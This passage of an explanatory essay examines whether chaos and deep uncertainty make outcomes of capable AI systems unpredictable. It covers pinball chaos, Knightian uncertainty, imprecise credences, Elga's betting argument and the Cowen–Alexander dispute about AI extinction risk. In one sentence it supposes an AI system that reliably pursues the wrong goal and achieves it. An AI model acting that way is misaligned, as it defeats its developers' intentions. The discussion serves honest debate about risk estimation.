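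None of this makes every position equally likely. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's analysis, points out that people can often still predict the statistics of a chaotic process, meaning one that magnifies small differences in this way. A simple example is to take a number $x$ between 0 and 1, replace it with $4x(1-x)$, and repeat. An error doubles with each step on average, so an error of one part in ten billion grows to the size of the whole range in about 33 steps. But for almost any starting number, the results fall between 0 and 0.1 about 20 per cent of the time and between 0.45 and 0.55 only about 6 per cent of the time. Similarly, nobody can say months ahead whether it will rain in London on a particular day, but everyone expects July to be warmer than January.

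### Steering without seeing far ahead

Heninger also explained why some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball with the flippers, then aim for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them. They avoid the chaotic parts of the board and score mostly where they can predict what the ball will do. He took this as evidence that chaos limits skill, because players improve by avoiding it.

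One reader of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* replied that this is what control usually looks like. Someone who avoids difficult situations can get good results without performing like a genius. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a companion post, said that intelligence is more about pushing the world in an intended direction than about predicting it.

Regular corrections can keep a growing error small. Suppose the ball starts within 0.1 mm of its intended path. If nobody touches it, the error grows to 0.5, 2.5, 12.5 and then 62.5 mm over four bounces. If a device observes the ball after each bounce and nudges it back to within 0.1 mm of its path, the error never exceeds 0.5 mm, even after a thousand bounces. If the device acts only after every second bounce, the limit is 2.5 mm. The device never needs to predict more than two bounces ahead, but it must act before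 the error becomes too large for it to correct, as it would if the device could act only after every fourth bounce.

In Heninger's version of the game, nothing can touch the ball while it is between the discs, so the reply doesn't refute his 12-bounce limit. But that limit applies to prediction, or to aiming the ball once and then leaving it alone, and doesn't carry over to a system that can keep watching and correcting.

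*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects to broader versions of the argument, which claim that chaos would prevent a superintelligence from being much more capable than people. It points out that the same reasoning would imply that humans can't achieve much either. This is a good objection to the claim that chaos makes the world uncontrollable. But AI Impacts argues more narrowly that even the best possible player can't do very well on tasks that depend on predicting chaotic motion. If people are already close to that limit, greater intelligence would gain little on those tasks.

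### How much comes off the forecast

Randomness can lower the probability that a capable system reaches its goal, but how much depends on the source of the randomness. A system's own deliberate randomising doesn't lower it, because the system randomises only between options that it rates equally. An opponent's randomising can lower it a lot. For example, if a beginner rolls a die to choose between rock, paper and scissors, a win, a draw and a loss are equally likely, however capable the other player is.

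When a win with rock pays double, the beginner can toss a coin twice, playing rock after two heads, scissors after two tails and paper otherwise. No opponent can beat this plan on average, but the outcomes are no longer equally likely. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the beginner wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, and each defeat loses twice as much as a win earns. This defence works only because the game is small enough for a beginner to find the safe plan, whereas a beginner who picks chess moves with dice will lose faster.

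Inconsistency matters most on long tasks. If a system makes a random slip on 1 per cent of its steps, and any slip ruins the task, the chance of failure rises with the number of steps.

| Steps in the task | No slips repaired | Nine slips in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

The table gives the probability of success. A system that can't notice its slips will almost certainly fail at a 500-step task, however good its plan is. If a failed attempt does no harm, the system can also start again. Five attempts at the 100-step task give it a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, even if it never repairs a slip. Starting again doesn't help when the first failure is irreversible, as at the nuclear power plant.

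When a system becomes less likely to succeed, the other possible outcomes don't all become more likely by the same amount. A model that usually fixes a software fault is much more likely to fail by leaving one test broken than by writing a different program. Consistent errors also have different effects from inconsistent ones. A system that reliably pursues the wrong goal will disappoint its developers, but it may still be very likely to achieve that goal.

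Chaos makes some goals almost impossible, such as getting an untouched pinball to hit a chosen disc on its thirtieth bounce. It interferes much less with goals that a system can approach in stages, correcting its course as it goes. The number of such goals depends partly on who controls the surroundings. Heninger noticed that some pinball ramps release extra balls after a player has used them a few times. He guessed that the designers were trying to reintroduce chaos because professionals had become so good at avoiding it that the game was boring.

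## Declining to give a probability

The debater who defended a 50/50 chance of survival eventually offered to drop the number and call the situation Knightian uncertainty. Many philosophers and some economists similarly hold that when people know too little, no probabilities are justified, whether equal or unequal.

Declining to give a probability is different from saying 50 per cent. Suppose someone knows only that a game ends in a win, a draw or a loss. They can answer "I can't say" about each result without contradicting themselves, but if they answer "one half" each time, their probabilities add up to 150 per cent. Someone who gives a claim a probability of one half should also be willing to pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, whereas someone who declines to give a probability has made no such commitment.

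### Evidence that points to no number

The philosopher Adam Elga opposes the view that we should sometimes decline to give a probability, but he explains its appeal well by comparing three situations in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010). In the first, a biased coin has landed heads in 83 per cent of thousands of tosses, so we should be about 83 per cent confident of heads next time. In the second, we have almost no evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but a figure close to 50 per cent is clearly right. In the third, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and no figure seems clearly right for the probability that the next object will be toothpaste.

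Nobody has records of similar bags, and the situation has no symmetry that would justify applying the principle of indifference, so answers of 18, 54 and 91 per cent all seem arbitrary. A faster computer could help find a distant digit of π, but it wouldn't help here because the evidence is lacking.

Knightian uncertainty is named after the economist Frank Knight, who insisted that it was radically different from measurable uncertainty, which he called "risk". John Maynard Keynes gave the price of copper in twenty years as an example. *Knightian Uncertainty*, a paper on decision theory and regulation, argues that such uncertainty is real and creates unsolved problems for both fields.

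People still have to make decisions in such cases. One rule that needs no probabilities is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The choice then depends only on the worst outcomes. If human extinction is possible both with and without advanced AI, the two options have the same worst outcome, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

### Why people talk past each other

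The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought disagreements about Knightian uncertainty were spoiling discussions of AI risk. His *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023) describes two ways of reporting a belief. Some people report what their model of the world implies. Others first adjust for gaps in the model that they can't identify. Someone in the second group who can't imagine any plausible future in which humans and aliens cooperate might still put the chance at 10, 20 or 30 per cent.

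In Ngo's imagined conversation, one person gives AI catastrophe a probability of 90 per cent. The other asks how anyone can be so confident about something unprecedented. The first answers that they have thought about it a great deal and see hardly any way for humanity to survive. The second replies that nobody can see that far ahead. Both get frustrated, and they never discuss why survival looks so difficult. Ngo said his own debate with Yudkowsky kept going wrong in this way.

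He suggested starting with a statement such as "I see very few plausible ways for us to survive". Listeners can examine the reasons for that statement even if they would translate it into different probabilities, such as 10, 50 or 90 per cent.

Ngo's version of Knightian uncertainty is milder than Knight's because Ngo thinks people can estimate it by considering how long they have studied a subject and how many of their predictions have come true. He suggested reporting three figures, for "true", "false" and "Knightian uncertainty", but noted that people often add the third to whichever side they think doesn't have the burden of proof.

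That habit can greatly change the probability someone reports. Suppose they have 40 per cent confidence in their model, and the model gives catastrophe a probability of 90 per cent. The three figures are then 36 per cent for catastrophe, 4 per cent for survival and 60 per cent for Knightian uncertainty. They will report a 36 per cent chance of catastrophe if they think the burden of proof is on people who predict catastrophe, and 96 per cent if they think the burden is on people who predict survival. Ngo called the practice unprincipled and preferred not to report probabilities on these subjects at all.

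One commenter added that doubting a pessimistic model is reassuring only if the alternative is more optimistic. If the person in this example would otherwise give catastrophe a probability of 5 per cent, their overall probability is 39 per cent. If they would otherwise give it 95 per cent, their overall probability is 93 per cent, higher than the model's own figure.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

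Ngo was cautious partly because the right answer to a question may be something nobody has thought of. Nobody 200 years ago could have named computer science as the fastest-moving science of 2023. The physicist David Deutsch thinks this problem affects every attempt to predict the future of civilisation.

In an interview with Joe Walker, *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch argued that new knowledge will shape the future, and that nobody can predict new knowledge because predicting it would mean already having it. In 1900, scientists had only just discovered radioactivity, so a forecast of energy production would have left out nuclear power. Even someone who had somehow learned that nuclear power was coming might have wrongly predicted that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming, because they wouldn't have known that an environmental movement would turn people against it.

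*David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a summary of a talk Deutsch gave in Oxford in 2011, reports his view that the concept of probability is out of place here because we don't know what the possible outcomes are. When Walker asked about the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years, Deutsch said we should not use such figures to decide which dangers to address. He made an exception for cases where a good explanation supplies the probability, such as the chance that an object from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth.

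His argument has the same form and the same limit as Vinge's Principle. A weak player can be confident that Kasparov will win without knowing what ideas he will use, including any he hasn't had yet. New knowledge can therefore affect how something happens without making the result unpredictable.

A defender of Deutsch could answer that chess is a special case. The rules determine what counts as winning, and nothing Kasparov thinks of during the game will change them. Outside chess, discoveries can change what people want as well as what they can do, and many people are making them at once. These differences make a confident forecast about civilisation much harder to justify than one about a chess game.

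But Deutsch accepts predictions based on good explanations, and he predicted in the interview that human knowledge will affect the atmosphere more in future than it does now. "Kasparov will win because he is much the better player" seems to meet his standard. On his view, someone who predicts the results of a capable system's actions would have to explain why those results should follow. This doesn't support step 4, because "we can't predict it" doesn't explain why every outcome should be equally likely.

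In the talk, Deutsch said that attempts to predict the unknowable are biased towards bad outcomes. One reader of the summary replied that people who know their estimates are too pessimistic should make them more optimistic until they can't tell which way the estimates are wrong. The reader added that we can give some probability to "a discovery that makes the problem irrelevant". Similarly, the forecaster of 200 years ago could have said that the fastest-moving science would probably be one that didn't exist yet.

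### Using a set of probabilities

Philosophers also avoid choosing a single number by using an imprecise credence, which represents a belief as a set of probabilities. In Elga's example, someone's probability that the next object in a stranger's bag is toothpaste might range from 10 to 80 per cent. If the same choice is best under every probability in the set, the person should make that choice. Otherwise, on the most common version of the view, the person may choose either way.

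Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste. The table compares its average value with its price.

| Price of the ticket | Average result of buying it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | Between a $5 gain and a $75 gain | Buy |
| $40 | Between a $30 loss and a $40 gain | Left open |
| $90 | Between an $80 loss and a $10 loss | Don't buy |

Someone who gave toothpaste a probability of 50 per cent would have to buy at $40. Someone with the range may buy or refuse at that price, but would have to buy at $5, like anyone else.

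We can also use a set of probabilities to compare tickets whose ranges of value overlap. Suppose a second ticket pays $100 only if the next object is toothpaste and a fair coin lands heads. It is worth between $5 and $40, and the first ticket is worth between $10 and $80. Whichever probability in the set we use, the first ticket is worth twice as much, so it is the better ticket.

People with imprecise credences can learn too. In the 20-turn game, suppose an observer's probability that the player is the expert ranges from 10 to 80 per cent. If the player's first five choices are all good, the range becomes 78 to 99 per cent. But an observer whose range starts with every probability between 0 and 1 can't narrow it this way. However many good choices they see, some starting probability is low enough to leave them doubtful, and the range stays the same. The evidence therefore makes no difference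 to them, as with an observer who gives every sequence of results equal probability.

### The objection from betting

Critics reply that people reveal a probability whenever they make a choice. One reader of the summary of Deutsch's talk imagined forcing someone to bet on an election but letting them choose the side. If they can't decide between $3 if the Democrats win and $1 if the Democrats lose, their probability of a Democratic win seems to be 25 per cent, since both bets would then be worth 75 cents on average.

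A forced choice shows what a person will do, but not that their evidence supports that exact figure. Someone whose probability ranges from 10 to 80 per cent could pick either side of this bet, and might pick differently tomorrow without learning anything new. Outside the thought experiment, they could also refuse to bet.

Elga argued that this freedom to refuse leads to irrational behaviour. He imagined offering someone two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one straight after the other:

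- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

The person cares only about money and knows in advance that both bets will be offered. Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5. Bet A is worth taking if the probability of rain is below 60 per cent, and bet B if it is above 40 per cent, so anyone with a precise probability will take at least one.

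Now suppose the person's probability of rain ranges from 10 to 80 per cent. Bet A's average result then ranges from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and bet B's from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. This doesn't settle whether to take either bet, so the person may refuse both and miss the certain $5 that taking them together would bring. Elga thought no perfectly rational person would do this.

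He considered several ways to prevent it. One is to act on the midpoint of the range, 45 per cent. But it would be odd if evidence too vague to support a probability of exactly 45 per cent required someone to value a $100 ticket at exactly $45. Another is to say that refusing bet A narrows the range to between 60 and 80 per cent, so the person then takes bet B. Elga objected that this changes a belief about rain without any new evidence about rain. By the same rule, someone who put on a waterproof poncho would have to become more confident that it will rain.

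A third idea is that someone who refuses bet A should plan to take bet B. Elga replied that a person who has refused bet A faces the same possible gains and losses from bet B as a person who was never offered bet A. If both care only about money, it is hard to see why one must take bet B and the other may refuse it.

Some defenders accept the result. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that a rational person need not use the same probability in both decisions. Others dispute the reasoning. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argued that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defended a cautious rule of choosing the option whose lowest average result across the set is highest.

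Someone who applies the cautious rule to each of Elga's bets separately refuses both, because the lowest average results are losses of $5 and $7.50. The same rule can lead them to accept both if they look ahead and add up the results of the two bets. After taking bet A, they would take bet B as well, because that guarantees a $5 profit. After refusing bet A, they would refuse bet B too and end up with nothing. They therefore take both bets, without ever having to change their beliefs or follow a plan they no longer like.

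This answers Elga's example, but someone who follows the cautious rule will turn down many bets that most of the probabilities in the set favour, because they treat rain as 10 per cent likely when considering a bet on it and 80 per cent likely when considering a bet against it. The rule also requires a range with exact endpoints, and evidence that can't support a probability of exactly 45 per cent may not support an endpoint of exactly 10 per cent either.

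Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, tried to avoid Elga's conclusion by treating imprecise credence as a kind of vagueness. The word "bald" is vague because no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest. On one common account of vagueness, a statement is definitely true if it is true however we make the vague term precise. By that standard, refusing both bets is definitely a mistake, because it is a mistake whatever precise probability we give to rain, but which bet to take can remain indefinite.

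The dispute matters for large decisions, because very wide sets of probabilities could fail to settle them. In a 2026 post also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a forum writer agreed with Elga, and so was not troubled by an argument that impartial altruists have no reason to prefer any action over another, since that argument relies on imprecise credences.

Even if Elga is right, step 4 doesn't follow. He argued that a perfectly rational person has precise probabilities, but allowed that people with the same evidence might reasonably have different ones. A probability of 23 per cent would satisfy his argument as well as one of 50 per cent.

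### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

In a March 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical new technology. Nobody knew at the start what fire, the printing press or fossil fuels would bring. He recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, treating every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. He also warned that people who keep arguing about such futures become too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to imagine than the ways a society might hold together.

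Cowen then considered the objection that no one would board a plane without knowing whether it could land safely. He answered that we can't stay on the ground, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. Since we face radical uncertainty whatever we do, he argued, we should ask what we might gain. He thought that AI could bring immense benefits, help with other existential risks and prolong American leadership, and that waiting might let China take the lead. He therefore favoured going ahead, though he supported work on making AI safer and had funded some of it. Later that spring he republished the essay as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), with the argument unchanged.

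In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accused Cowen of the fallacy of reasoning from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". Alexander couldn't tell exactly how Cowen's argument was meant to work, so he considered three versions.

One argument is that things rarely wipe out humanity, so AI probably won't. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. The situation would be radically uncertain, but few people would find that reassuring. Past frequencies also depend on which cases someone counts. None of about a hundred major inventions has killed everyone, but Alexander claimed that more intelligent human species had wiped out their predecessors about a dozen times out of a dozen.

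The second version is that extinction is only one possibility among, say, a hundred, so its probability is 1 per cent. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, or they might be dead. But inventing more peaceful stories about the aliens doesn't make the ship safer. The third version is that we should give a danger zero probability until someone proves it is real. Alexander compared this to doctors who dismissed human-to-human spread of the new coronavirus because nobody had yet studied it.

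Alexander put the probability of extinction from AI at 33 per cent, and said that total uncertainty about a statement calls for 50 per cent. His example was "are bloxors greeblic?", which uses made-up words. But by that rule, someone who knows nothing about a game would have to give a win, a draw and a loss 50 per cent each, which adds up to 150 per cent.

Alexander's charge fits only part of what Cowen wrote. Cowen expected a great deal of harmful disruption and didn't say that everything would be fine, though he thought the good would considerably outweigh the bad. He argues for going ahead by comparing it with the alternative, and Alexander's reply doesn't address Cowen's claim that the old stability is ending anyway.

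The charge does fit Cowen's statement that existential risk is "a distant possibility, just like every other future". Specific scenarios can all be unlikely while an outcome that many of them share is not. If there are 1,000 equally likely scenarios and humanity dies out in 300 of them, each scenario has a probability of 0.1 per cent, but extinction has a probability of 30 per cent. Calling extinction distant is also a judgement about its probability, which a radical agnostic isn't in a position to make.

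Cowen's examples concern the effects of technologies over decades or centuries, and he accepted that people can make imperfect short-term predictions. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* used this distinction against him, arguing that engineers can warn that a particular nuclear plant design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change the world.

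Imprecise credences help show what Cowen's conclusion requires. Suppose the probability of catastrophe if AI development continues at full speed ranges from 10 to 80 per cent, and slowing down would reduce that probability by a tenth of its value. Slowing down then lowers the probability by between 1 and 8 percentage points. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 units, slowing down is worth it at every probability in the range when it involves a loss of less than 1 unit, and at none when the loss is more than 8. If the loss is between 1 and 8 units, the range doesn't settle the choice.

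Slowing down might instead increase the danger, for example by letting a less careful country take the lead or by delaying help with other risks. If it does, and has no other benefit, going ahead is the better choice under every probability in the set. Cowen gave reasons of this kind, but they are predictions about rival countries and about what AI will be able to do, so his case for going ahead depends on forecasts as well as on agnosticism.
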